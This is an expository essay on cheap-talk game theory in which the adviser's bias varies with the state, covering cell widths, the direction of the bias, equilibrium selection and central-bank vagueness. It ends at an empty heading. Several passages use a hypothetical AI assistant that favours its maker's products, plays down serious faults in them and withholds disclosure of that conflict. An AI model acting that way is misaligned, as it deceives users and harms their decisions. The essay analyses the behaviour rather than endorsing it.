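# Strategic communication when the adviser's bias depends on the situation

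## The advice game and a bias that changes with the situation

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that deals with advice between parties whose interests differ. The sender knows a fact that matters for a decision. The receiver makes the decision and can learn that fact only from the sender. For example, the sender may be a stock analyst advising an investor, or a civil servant advising a minister. Most work on the subject builds on the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

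In the textbook version of that model, the sender always wants the receiver to go further than the receiver would choose, by a fixed distance that economists call the bias. Many advisers have a bias that varies with the situation. An analyst may be candid about most companies but flatter the few that pay the analyst's bank, so the bias is zero in some reports and large in others. The practical question is whether such an adviser's reports are still informative where the two sides disagree, especially if those cases are rare and important.

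### The game

The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world, θ, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. It might represent a company's prospects, with 0 the worst and 1 the best. The sender learns θ exactly, then sends the receiver any message they choose. The receiver reads the message without seeing θ and picks an action *a*, also a number, such as how much to invest.

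The receiver's payoff is −(a − θ)², so the receiver's best action equals the state, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The sender's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is the bias. If b = 0.04 and the state is 0.50, the receiver's best action is 0.50, but the sender prefers 0.54. Both players know b and the payoffs, but only the sender knows θ.

The talk is cheap because the message itself appears in neither player's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the receiver. The sender cannot commit in advance to a rule for reporting, nor can the receiver commit to a rule for responding. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from the notes for a graduate course at MIT, uses the absence of these two commitments to distinguish cheap talk from related models of persuasion and delegation.

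Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can inform the receiver because the receiver's response affects the sender, even though the message itself does not do so directly. A sender who shares some of the receiver's interests will suffer from the receiver's mistakes. In their example, a firm must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the firm the truth. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, because it pays better, her claim to high ability carries no information. In the intermediate case, she would like the firm to think her slightly abler than she is, but she fears a job she cannot handle. The bias b measures how much she would like to exaggerate.

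Game theorists predict what will happen by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone. In equilibrium, the sender chooses, in every state, a message that leads to the action the sender likes best among those the available messages can produce. The receiver correctly infers from the sender's strategy what each message reveals about the state, and chooses the best action given that information. With squared losses, the best action is the average of the states in which the sender sends that message.

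The game always has an equilibrium in which messages convey no information, which economists call babbling. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make messages depend on the state, and because they do not, the receiver is right to ignore them. Although the definition of equilibrium allows babbling, Farrell and Rabin find it an absurd prediction when the parties' interests coincide and they share a language, since people start from what words usually mean and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead.

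### What a constant bias permits

Full candour is not an equilibrium for any b above zero. If the receiver took every figure at face value, a sender in state 0.50 would report 0.54. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.04, the sender would report 0.58, and so on without end. Farrell and Rabin explain that vague messages can solve this problem. If the receiver recognises only a few possible meanings, the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to tempt the sender.

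Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The sender divides the range of states into intervals, or cells, and reveals only which cell contains the truth. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) put right in a *Corrigendum*; the theorem stands.)

The widths of the cells follow from one condition. Take two neighbouring cells, the lower running from θₙ₋₁ to θₙ and the upper from θₙ to θₙ₊₁. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its cell. A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary θₙ must be indifferent between the two messages. If that sender strictly preferred the upper one, so would a sender just below the boundary, who would then abandon the lower message, and the division would collapse. Indifference means that the two midpoints lie equally far from the sender's ideal action, θₙ + b:

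θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

(θₙ₊₁ − θₙ) = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each cell is 4b wider than the one below it. This extra width is the only thing that stops a sender who leans upward from claiming the next cell up, because it puts that cell's midpoint too far above the action the sender wants.

The widths keep growing and must add up to 1, so the number of cells is limited. If the first cell has width w and there are N cells, the total is Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since w must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. For b = 0.04, this term is 0.96 with four cells and 1.60 with five, so four is the maximum, and w = (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01. The most detailed advice possible therefore has cells of width 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. At the 0.18 boundary, for example, the sender would like an action of 0.22,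 and the two on offer, 0.095 and 0.345, are both 0.125 away, as the condition requires.

How much is this advice worth? The receiver's loss is the average squared distance between the action and the state. Inside a cell of width w that average is w²/12, and the state falls in the cell with probability w, so each cell contributes w³/12:

(0.01³ + 0.17³ + 0.33³ + 0.49³) / 12 = 0.0132.

Under babbling, the whole range is one cell and the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Even a sender with a known motive to exaggerate removes about 84 per cent of that loss. The top cell alone accounts for about three quarters of what remains.

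The vagueness also hurts the sender, whose loss is the receiver's loss plus b², for a total of 0.0148 here. If the receiver knew the truth, the sender's loss would be only b², or 0.0016. Both would gain if the sender could make a binding promise to tell the truth, but in cheap talk it can't.

The same bias also allows equilibria with one, two or three cells, in which the receiver's losses are 0.0833, 0.0224 and 0.0135 respectively. Economists usually study the equilibrium with the most cells. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both players prefer it before the sender learns the state. The figures below are for that equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for language models, gives the figures for biases up to 0.12.

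| Bias b | Most cells possible | Cell widths | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 |

With a constant bias, then, closer interests always mean better advice.

### A bias that depends on the state

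Crawford and Sobel's general model already allowed the bias to vary in size, but not to vanish. In Wolitzky's statement of the assumptions, the sender's preferred action must exceed the receiver's by at least some minimum amount in every state, and the proof that the number of cells is finite uses that gap. The assumption therefore excludes a sender who agrees with the receiver in some states but not others.

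Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, replaces the constant b with a bias function b(θ), the sender's preferred action minus the receiver's in state θ. It can be positive, negative or zero. The derivation at the boundary barely changes, because it only ever used the preferences of a sender standing exactly on that boundary. For equally likely states it gives

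θₙ₊₁ − 2θₙ + θₙ₋₁ = 4b(θₙ).

The left side of the equation is the width of the upper cell minus the width of the lower one. The upper cell is wider if the sender leans upward at the boundary, narrower if the sender leans downward, and equally wide if the sender and receiver agree there. The boundaries must start at 0, end at 1, and satisfy the equation at every boundary in between.

The equation assumes that all states are equally likely and that the sender's ideal action, θ + b(θ), rises with the state. If some states are more likely than others, the receiver's best response moves away from the midpoint of the cell, which Dilmé treats as a second bias, on the receiver's side. The second assumption fails when a large upward bias stops abruptly. For example, if the sender's bias is 0.2 in states just below 0.6 and zero above, a sender in state 0.59 wants the same action as a sender in state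 0.79. The two may well send the same message, so the states that lead to a given message need not form a single interval.

It is tempting to summarise b(θ) by its average and read the answer off the table. The boundary equation shows how badly this can go. Compare three senders whose bias averages 0.04 over all states:

- With a constant bias of 0.04, the receiver's loss is 0.0132, as before.
- With b(θ) = 0.08θ, which rises from 0 to 0.08, there is no upper limit on the number of cells. They can become ever finer near θ = 0, where the two sides agree, and the loss falls towards 0.0080.
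- With b(θ) = 0.08(1 − θ), which falls from 0.08 to 0, at most three cells fit, with widths of about 0.08, 0.37 and 0.55. The loss is 0.0181.

The last loss is more than twice the second, although the two functions are mirror images and contain the same amount of disagreement. Each cell is as wide as the one below it plus an additional amount, so an upward bias does more damage at the bottom of the range than at the top, because the added width carries up through many more cells.

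A constant bias of zero would permit full candour, but a bias that only averages zero can still prevent it. Dilmé considers linear biases that cross zero at θ = ½. When the bias rises with θ (an outward bias), advice is vague about the extreme states. When it falls (an inward bias), advice is vague about the middle states, where the two sides agree. An average can also hide a rare divergence, since a bias of 0.5 in one state out of fifty adds only 0.01 to it.

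### Who can see the context

So far, θ has included everything that shapes the bias. In practice, the bias often depends on the context, meaning the kind of situation in which the advice is given, and it matters a good deal who can see that context.

Stock analysis provides a documented case. In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook, the head of the US brokerage regulator FINRA, recalls that twelve firms published biased research during the dot-com boom to curry favour with investment banking clients. The legal settlement that followed made the firms manage conflicts between their research and their banking business. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has since agreed to end those special terms, subject to court approval. Cook attributes this to changes in the general rules on research since the settlement. A hypothetical second case is an AI assistant that compares products fairly except when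 one of them comes from the company that built the assistant.

Suppose first that the receiver can see the context, as when the investor knows which companies are the bank's clients or the user can see the maker's name on the product. The problem splits into separate games, each with its own bias. Disagreement in one does no harm in the others, so the investor only needs to read the client reports more sceptically. If one company in ten is a client and the bias there is a constant 0.04, the investor can get exact reports on the other nine and an average loss of 0.00132, a tenth of the figure calculated above.

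The problem is worse if only the sender knows the context. The bank may be courting a company in private, so the investor cannot tell whether a report of "strong prospects" is candid or flattering. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find that full revelation is impossible if investors have even slight doubts about whether an analyst's incentives match their own. Investors who suspect that some reports are exaggerated will discount all high reports, which gives even an analyst whose incentives do match theirs a reason to inflate the true figure. Under certain conditions, analysts with matching incentives in the model can still convey bad news credibly, but never good news. Analysts also use coarse categories in equilibrium, like those in brokerage ratings, even though no rule requires them.

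The context may also be part of the state. Let θ be the severity of a fault in the maker's product, and suppose the assistant reports small faults candidly but plays down serious ones. The user knows whose product it is and may know the assistant's whole pattern of bias, but doesn't know whether this fault is serious, because that is what the assistant is reporting on. This is the case that b(θ) describes and that the boundary equation solves. Dilmé distinguishes it from models like Morgan and Stocken's, in which the bias does not depend on the state but the receiver is unsure of its size.

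This distinction affects which remedies work. A rule that makes banks name their clients reveals the hidden context, so investors can treat the two kinds of report differently. The faulty product has no comparable label, because disclosing that the assistant's interests differ from the user's would reveal that the fault is serious. An assistant that wants to play down serious faults has an incentive to withhold that disclosure.

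## How the direction of the bias shapes what can be said

The biases 0.08θ and 0.08(1 − θ) have such different effects because the first makes the sender lean away from the state where the two sides agree, while the second makes the sender lean towards it.

Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, distinguishes four main directions:

- Upward: the sender wants a higher action than the receiver in every state, so b(θ) is always positive.
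- Downward: the sender wants a lower action in every state, so b(θ) is always negative.
- Outward: the sender wants an action at least as low as the receiver does in the lowest state, and at least as high in the highest. In symbols, b(0) ≤ 0 ≤ b(1).
- Inward: the sender wants a higher action than the receiver in the lowest state and a lower one in the highest, so b(0) > 0 > b(1).

An analyst who flatters every company has an upward bias. A divisional manager has an outward bias if they want the division's budget to change more with its fortunes than head office would like. Dilmé's example of an inward bias is a central bank. Private firms want their investment to match current conditions, while the bank also has a long-term goal and would like them to react less.

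The outward and inward types depend only on the bias in the two extreme states, and the bias may change sign several times in between. Some biases fit none of the four types. For example, 0.08(1 − θ) is positive everywhere except in the top state, where it is zero.

### When the number of cells has a limit

Gordon's main theorem, from a 2010 manuscript, concerns how many cells an equilibrium can have. If there is an equilibrium with a given number of cells, there is also one with every smaller number, down to one. The number of cells has a maximum if the bias is upward or downward, as Crawford and Sobel had shown. If the bias is outward, there is no maximum, so there are equilibria with any finite number of cells. If the bias is inward, there may or may not be a maximum.

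If there are infinitely many boundaries between 0 and 1, they must accumulate at some point. Near that point, the widths of neighbouring cells approach zero, and so does the difference between them. The boundary equation sets this difference equal to 4b, so the bias must be zero at that point. The bias therefore cannot be upward in every state or downward in every state.

There can be infinitely many cells only if the sender and receiver agree in some state and the cells get narrower towards it. Cells widen in the direction the sender leans, so they narrow towards an agreement state only if the sender leans away from it. A continuous outward bias is at or below zero in the lowest state and at or above zero in the highest, so it always provides such a state unless the two sides agree over a whole interval of states.

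Economists had worked out cases with a linear bias before Gordon's general result. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied a case in which the two sides agree at one end of the range. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, which is mainly about letting the informed party decide, also showed that a linear bias can support infinitely many messages.

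### A sender who exaggerates the extremes

Take the outward bias b(θ) = 0.125(θ − 0.5), with all states equally likely. The two sides agree at 0.5. In state 1 the sender wants an action of 1.0625, and in state 0 an action of −0.0625. Let x be a boundary's distance above the middle, so that x = θ − 0.5. The boundary equation becomes

xₙ₊₁ = 2.5xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

The equation holds if each boundary is twice as far from the middle as the previous one. After distances of 1/8 and 1/4, for example, the next is 2.5 × 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/2, which reaches the end of the range. The finest equilibrium therefore has boundaries at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, on both sides of the middle. At the boundary 0.75, the sender would like an action of 0.78125, which is equally far from the two available actions, 0.6875 and 0.875.

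On each side, the cells have widths 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their cubes add up to 1/56, so the two sides together give 1/28. Dividing by 12, as before, gives a receiver's loss of 1/336, or about 0.0030. The ten-cell equilibrium comes within 2 per cent of this figure, so getting close to it doesn't require infinitely many messages.

*The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) gives a general formula for this kind of bias. If the two sides agree at one end of the range and the bias grows from there with slope k, the receiver's loss is 4k/(4k + 3) of the loss under babbling. Each half of this example is a game of this kind. Babbling within each half would leave a loss of 1/48, and a slope of 0.125 makes the fraction 1/7, so the loss is again 1/336.

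The fraction stays below one however steep the bias becomes, so the loss never reaches 1/48. Even a sender with greatly exaggerated preferences can credibly tell the receiver which side of the middle the state is on, and that alone removes three quarters of the loss under babbling. By contrast, a constant bias of only 0.25 would end communication.

Alonso and Rantakari also prove that a mediator cannot improve on this equilibrium. A mediator is a trusted third party who hears the sender's report in private and then recommends an action to the receiver, perhaps adding some randomness. Randomness usually helps when the bias is constant, because a risk-averse sender has less reason to exaggerate if the more favourable recommendations are also less predictable. With this outward bias, neither randomness nor further rounds of conversation would help the receiver.

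The proof is simplest when the agreement state lies at one end of the range. With equally likely states and a linear bias of this kind, any arrangement that is better for the receiver than the infinite equilibrium must also be better for the sender in that end state. But the infinite equilibrium already gives the sender exactly the action they want there, so no such arrangement exists. For an agreement state inside the range, the proof joins two such games, and the result still holds.

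The formula assumes that all states are equally likely. Alonso and Rantakari compare this case with two others that have the same variance but in which states near the point of agreement are more likely. If the sender's ideal action is 1.125θ, the receiver's remaining loss is 14 per cent of the variance when states are equally likely, 16 per cent when the probability falls linearly to zero, and 20 per cent when it falls exponentially. The advice is worst in the exponential case even though the average disagreement is smallest. The receiver knows that low states are more likely than high ones within each cell, and so responds cautiously to every message. The cells must then widen faster to stop the sender from exaggerating.

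### A sender who plays down the extremes

Now reverse the sign, so that b(θ) = −0.125(θ − 0.5). The disagreement in each state is exactly as large as before, but the sender now wants actions closer to the middle. In state 1 the ideal action is 0.9375, and in state 0 it is 0.0625. The boundary equation becomes

xₙ₊₁ = 1.5xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

At most five cells fit, with widths of 1/22, 3/11, 4/11, 3/11 and 1/22. Six cells would need boundaries at the middle and at distances y, 1.5y and 1.25y from it, which is impossible because each boundary must lie further out than the last.

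| Number of cells | Receiver's loss, outward bias | Receiver's loss, inward bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0095 | 0.0098 |
| 4 | 0.0058 | 0.0069 |
| 5 | 0.0043 | 0.0074 |
| 6 | 0.0036 | none |
| No limit | 0.0030 | none |

The average size of the disagreement is 0.03125 in both columns. A sender with a constant upward bias of that size would leave a loss of 0.0101 at best, so both of these senders are more useful. The outward sender leaves less than half the smallest loss possible with the inward sender.

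The inward sender is vaguest in the middle of the range, where the two sides agree. A sender in state 0.5 has no reason to mislead the receiver, but senders in nearby states would also send any message that identified that state. In the four-cell equilibrium, the cells have widths of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and the two middle messages lead to actions of 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose there were also a message meaning "exactly 0.5", and the receiver took it literally. Every sender in a state between about 0.405 and 0.595 would prefer an action of 0.5 to 1/3 or 2/3 and would send that message, so it could not keep its exact meaning.

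The boundary equation describes the same problem in terms of how width grows from one cell to the next. An inward-biased sender leans upward below the middle, which makes each cell wider than the one below it, and downward above the middle, which makes each cell wider than the one above it. The cells therefore widen from both ends towards the middle. With an outward bias, they widen from the middle towards the ends.

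Reports about extreme states are more precise under the inward bias. In its four-cell equilibrium the end cells are 1/6 wide, compared with 1/4 in the best outward equilibrium. A sender who wants to play down extreme news can still report it fairly precisely, because the milder messages cover such broad ranges that sending one would produce a response too mild even for that sender.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant that plays down serious faults in its maker's product. If its bias is −0.08θ, the case is the mirror image of 0.08(1 − θ), and the three cells run from 0 to 0.55, from 0.55 to 0.92 and from 0.92 to 1. The user learns most precisely about the worst faults but gets a very vague report on the minor ones, even though the assistant has almost nothing to hide there.

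This depends on the user knowing the assistant's bias and reading its reports accordingly. A user who took "minor fault" to mean a fault near zero would underestimate many of the faults in the lowest cell.

### When communication makes the sender worse off

With a constant bias, the sender loses exactly as much from vagueness as the receiver does. Melumad and Shibano found that this shared interest in precision can disappear. If the two disagree enough, communication helps the receiver and harms the sender. They found this both when the receiver can commit to a rule for responding and when, as here, it cannot.

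A short calculation shows where the harm begins. Write the sender's ideal action as sθ + c, where s is how much it rises when the state rises by one unit. The receiver always chooses the average state given the message, so the receiver's errors are unrelated to the action chosen. Expanding the sender's squared loss and using this fact gives

sender's loss = (2s − 1) × receiver's loss + average squared bias.

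Alonso and Rantakari derive the equivalent relation between the two sides' payoffs. For a constant bias, s = 1 and the sender's loss equals the receiver's loss plus b². For the outward sender above, s = 1.125, so better information for the receiver helps the sender more than the receiver. For the inward sender, s = 0.875, and the sender still gains, but less than the receiver does. When s is below ½, the term containing the receiver's loss changes sign, so the sender loses whenever the receiver learns more.

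Suppose a sender's ideal action moves by only 0.3 when the state moves by 1, and the sender agrees with the receiver when the state is 0.5. Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5, which is never far from what the sender wants, and the sender's loss is 0.0075. In another equilibrium, the sender reveals whether the state is above or below 0.5. This cuts the receiver's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0208 but raises the sender's to 0.0325, because the receiver now chooses 0.25 or 0.75, and both are usually too extreme for the sender.

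The sender would prefer not to be asked, but still communicates once the receiver is listening. In state 0.9 this sender wants 0.62, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, the only other action on offer, so it does better by truthfully reporting which half the state is in. Melumad and Shibano suggest that such a preference may help explain why some parties try to avoid talking before a decision, and why laws and regulations limit what decision makers may ask.

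### Which equilibrium to expect

In the inward example, selecting the equilibrium with the most cells, as is usual, would be a poor choice because moving from four cells to five raises the receiver's loss from 0.0069 to 0.0074 and the sender's from 0.0065 to 0.0069.

Crawford and Sobel's argument for the most detailed equilibrium relies on a regularity condition. Under this condition, widening the first cell and recalculating the later boundaries from the boundary equation must move them all up. The condition fails in the inward example because widening the first cell by 0.01 moves the second, third and fourth boundaries up by 0.015, 0.0125 and about 0.004, but the fifth down by about 0.007.

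Gordon proposes to choose among equilibria by whether they would survive small mistakes. The players start close to an equilibrium and adjust in rounds. In each round, the receiver picks the best action for each cell, and the sender then redraws the boundaries to suit those actions. An equilibrium is iteratively stable if this process returns to it from every nearby starting point, including those with an extra, extremely thin cell at either end of the range.

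With an upward bias that meets Crawford and Sobel's condition, the only stable equilibrium is the one with the most cells. With an outward bias, no equilibrium with a finite number of cells is stable. In the example above, the sender in state 1 wants an action of 1.0625, but the highest action in any finite equilibrium is below 1. If the receiver starts answering a new message with an action close to 1, senders in the highest states will send that message, and the new cell will grow. Gordon does not define stability for infinite equilibria, so the test favours finer and finer reports but does not select a final outcome.

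With the inward bias, the five-cell equilibrium fails for a different reason. Suppose all four of its inner boundaries move up slightly, and the receiver's actions follow. The sender's ideal action rises by only 0.875 for each unit of the state, so each boundary tends to move further than the actions around it did. The fixed ends of the range limit this movement, but not enough when there are five cells. The displacement eventually grows by about 3.4 per cent a round until the top cell disappears, and the process then settles on the four-cell equilibrium. With four cells, the ends have more influence and the displacement shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a round.

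Gordon proves that this pattern holds for symmetric games with an inward bias, provided that the number of cells has a limit and there is only one equilibrium of each size. Except in borderline cases, the stable equilibrium has one cell fewer than the maximum. The proof uses a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the sender in state 0 likes the equilibrium action at least as much as the action the receiver would take if they knew the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed the test in 2008 and designed it for an upward bias, where no sender in any other state wants the receiver to believe that the state is 0.

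The test does not carry over directly to an inward bias, because either end of the range could serve as state 0. Gordon notes that in some games with an inward bias, the sender at one of the two ends wants to separate in every equilibrium, so requiring both ends to pass would rule out every equilibrium. In symmetric games the test is instead too weak, because two equilibria pass. In the example, the sender in state 0 wants 0.0625 and would get 0 by revealing the truth, an error of 0.0625. The errors in the equilibria with three, four and five cells are about 0.088, 0.021 and 0.040, so the last two pass because their errors are below 0.0625.

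Gordon combines this test with the adjustment process. If a symmetric equilibrium fails at one end, it also fails at the other, and adding a cell at each end leads to an equilibrium with two more cells. The two most detailed equilibria must therefore both pass, because no equilibrium has two more cells than either of them. But if an equilibrium passes, the one with one more cell is unstable under small shifts in its boundaries. This rules out the most detailed equilibrium and leaves the one with one fewer cell.

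When the inward bias is so steep that the sender's ideal action moves less than half as much as the state, an equilibrium can have at most two cells, and the stable equilibrium is babbling. By the calculation above, the sender then also prefers the receiver to remain ignorant. The receiver would gain a great deal from learning which half the state is in, but the two-cell equilibrium that would reveal this is unstable by Gordon's test.

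Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, strengthen the case for informative advice when the bias is upward. They assume that messages have a natural order, such as "sell", "hold" and "buy", that senders never use lower messages in higher states, and that receivers never respond to a higher message with a lower action. Then, if there are enough messages and Crawford and Sobel's condition holds, repeated adjustment leads from any starting point to the equilibrium with the most cells. Gordon's earlier result covered only starting points close to an equilibrium.

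Their example has a constant bias of 0.05 and three messages. Suppose every sender uses the middle message, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. Because the messages are ordered, the receiver must take the unused low message to mean state 0 and the unused high message to mean state 1, and would respond with actions 0 and 1. Senders below 0.2 then prefer the low message and senders above 0.7 prefer the high one, so babbling breaks down. The process ends at the three-cell equilibrium with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. If there are more messages than cells, senders end up using only the highest ones, so their language is inflated even though the receiver understands it correctly.

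Gordon and colleagues reach the same equilibrium by another argument, in which players repeatedly discard any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. They show that this reasoning can rule out babbling when the bias is outward. They offer no comparable result for an inward bias, so the prediction of one cell fewer than the maximum rests on Gordon's analysis of small mistakes. They also acknowledge that this procedure predicts behaviour badly in some well-known games.

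## How disagreement in some states makes reports in others less precise

The boundary equation is easy to solve for a constant or linear bias, but it rarely has a simple solution for other shapes because the width of each cell depends on all the others. Dilmé therefore assumes that the conflict of interest is small. The cells are then narrow, and a smooth curve describes how their width changes from state to state. The curve shows that disagreement in one state often makes reports about other states less precise. Dilmé's main application is to a central bank, whose vagueness economists have long tried to explain with the advice game.

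### Why a central bank speaks in ranges

In *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, Stein (1989) explained why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does not state its goals precisely. The Fed would like to manipulate expectations, so a precise statement would not be credible, but the Fed can credibly give a range that contains its goal.

In *Can the government talk cheap?*, Conlon sets out the model. The Fed has an exchange-rate target, T, that only it knows, and an interest-rate target that everyone knows is zero. It controls only next period's money supply. A larger supply raises the exchange rate but lowers the interest rate, so the Fed plans a compromise of T/2. But today's exchange rate depends on what the public expects, and it would hit the target if the public expected T. Since the public knows the Fed halves its target, the Fed would like the public to believe the target is 2T.

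This is an outward bias, because the two sides agree when T is zero and the exaggeration grows one for one with the target. The boundary equation becomes aₙ₊₁ = 6aₙ − aₙ₋₁, so each boundary lies about six times as far from zero as the one before. If all targets are equally likely, Alonso and Rantakari's formula implies that the finest version of these announcements still removes six-sevenths of the public's uncertainty, measured by the variance. The Fed names the right range for the reason Farrell and Rabin give. If it lies, in Stein's words, "it has to tell big lies, rather than small ones".

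Conlon doubts that anything prevents small lies. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) illustrates the problem with a regulator who has an ideal level of risk for banks, between 0 and 1, while the banks want 1/24 more. The regulator can credibly announce that its ideal is low (below 1/2), medium (1/2 to 5/6) or high (above 5/6). If the ideal is 2/3 and the regulator announces "medium", the banks choose 17/24. But if it announces "between 5/12 and 5/6", and the banks take the new range at face value, they choose exactly 2/3. Once banks expect the regulator to adjust its ranges this way, they will discount what it announces, and the three-way division will break down.

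The division survives if the banks treat the unfamiliar range as another way of saying "medium", or as a sign of confusion that calls for caution. Conlon finds it implausible that tiny changes in wording would cause such jumps in belief. The jumps are more plausible where custom fixes the possible messages, as with a broker's ratings, than in a free-form policy statement.

Stein's Fed wants to exaggerate, whereas Dilmé's central bank has an inward bias and wants a muted response. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2018) models a related motive. Its central bank dislikes bond-market volatility, so it moves its interest rate only gradually towards a private long-run target. Investors understand this and react more strongly to each move, which undoes some of the smoothing.

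Precision may itself unsettle markets. A study of Federal Reserve announcements from 1994 to 2025 found that markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise (described in Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements*, 2026). Gáti and Handlan (2025) show in *Reputation for Confidence* that, even without a conflict of interest, a central bank may be deliberately imprecise because the public misjudges how confident the bank is in its own forecasts. They find that internal Fed documents and newspaper reports largely fit this account.

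### From cell widths to a curve

Dilmé writes the bias as βb(θ), where β is its overall size and b(θ) now stands only for its shape. A constant bias of 0.04, for example, has β = 0.04 and b(θ) = 1. The coarseness of communication, c(θ), is the squared width of the cell containing θ, divided by β.

Suppose first that all states are equally likely. Let wₙ be the width of the cell below the boundary θₙ and wₙ₊₁ the width of the cell above it. The boundary equation is then

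wₙ₊₁ − wₙ = 4βb(θₙ).

Multiplying both sides by the sum of the two widths gives

wₙ₊₁² − wₙ² = 4βb(θₙ)(wₙ₊₁ + wₙ).

Dividing by β turns the left side into the change in coarseness from one cell to the next. The midpoints of the two cells are (wₙ₊₁ + wₙ)/2 apart, so coarseness changes by 8b(θₙ) per unit of distance. As β shrinks, the cells become narrower and the steps merge into a curve with slope

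c′(θ) = 8b(θ).

An adviser's bias in a state determines how fast precision changes around that state, but the level of precision there depends on the accumulated effect of bias in other states. Two advisers with the same bias in state 0.7 can report on it with very different precision if their biases differ in other states.

The curve also gives the receiver's loss. The average squared error in a cell is its squared width divided by 12, or βc(θ)/12, so the overall loss is β/12 times the average coarseness. When the bias is constant, c(θ) = 8θ, so the average coarseness is 4 and the loss is β/3. This is within 2 per cent of the exact figures given earlier for biases of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, but about 14 per cent too high for a bias of 0.12.

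Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full candour as the two sides' preferences converge. Dilmé adds how quickly this happens and how precision varies across states. Cell widths shrink with the square root of the bias, so a bias one quarter as large halves the widths and cuts the loss by three quarters. When the bias is small, the sender loses nearly as much as the receiver, and both lose mainly from vagueness, because the extra term in the sender's loss, the average squared bias, is of order β² and becomes negligible.

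### When some states are likelier than others

If states differ in probability, the receiver no longer chooses the midpoint of a cell. Let f(θ) be the density, which measures how likely states near θ are, and f′(θ) its slope. Within a narrow cell the density is close to a straight line, and the average state lies above the midpoint by the squared width times f′(θ)/12f(θ). The squared width is βc(θ), so the receiver's action moves towards the likelier states by β times

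(1/12) × (f′(θ)/f(θ)) × c(θ).

Dilmé calls this the receiver's endogenous bias. It is larger where the density is steeper relative to its level and where the cells are wider, because a vaguer message makes the receiver rely more on prior expectations. A receiver who loses more from errors in higher states adjusts upward in much the same way.

What matters for communication is the difference between the two biases:

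c′(θ) = 8 × [b(θ) − (1/12)(f′(θ)/f(θ))c(θ)].

A sender who is biased upward has less reason to exaggerate when higher states are more likely, because the receiver is already inclined to choose a higher action. When higher states are less likely, the receiver's caution adds to the conflict. With a constant upward bias, b(θ) = 1, coarseness in state 0.5 is 4 if all states are equally likely, 2.4 if the density rises linearly from zero, and about 5.2 if it falls linearly to zero.

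Multiplying the equation by f(θ)^(2/3) makes it possible to integrate, and the solution is

c(θ) = 8 × [∫ b(t) f(t)^(2/3) dt] / f(θ)^(2/3),

where the integral runs from a particular state θ* to θ. The integral adds up the bias in all the states between θ* and θ, and disagreement in a likely state counts for more than the same disagreement in an unlikely one. The denominator makes reports more precise, other things equal, in states that are themselves likely.

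### Where reports are most precise

Dilmé calls θ* the communicable state. The slope equation determines only how coarseness changes, so many curves satisfy it, some higher than others. A squared width can't be negative, which rules out any curve that dips below zero. The efficient equilibrium, which neither side could improve on without harming the other, corresponds to the lowest remaining curve. That curve touches zero at the communicable state.

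When all states are equally likely, one can find the communicable state by adding up the bias from state 0 to each state in turn, counting downward bias as negative. The communicable state is where this running total is lowest. The coarseness of any other state is eight times the amount by which its total exceeds the minimum.

The running total can reach its minimum only at state 0, if the bias there is upward or zero, at state 1, if the bias there is downward or zero, or at an agreement state with outward bias around it. Outward bias means that the sender leans down just below the agreement state and up just above it, so the running total stops falling and starts to rise there. Where the bias around an agreement state is inward, the running total peaks, so reports are vaguer there than in nearby states.

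The communicable state can even be the one where the two sides disagree most. If b(θ) = 1 − θ, they disagree most in state 0 and agree in state 1, but the running total rises throughout, so reports are most precise near 0 and vaguest near 1. Being at the bottom of the range helps make state 0 communicable, because a sender who leans upward has no lower state from which to exaggerate. The cells widen from there to state 1, as in the earlier example of 0.08(1 − θ).

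The spillover disappears when the receiver can see the context, as with an investor who knows which companies are the bank's clients. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, consider a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much capacity to build after both see a public study of future demand. The manager's wish for extra capacity grows with demand. In their main example, if the study were fully revealing, the manager could make five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand.

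### A more lenient central banker

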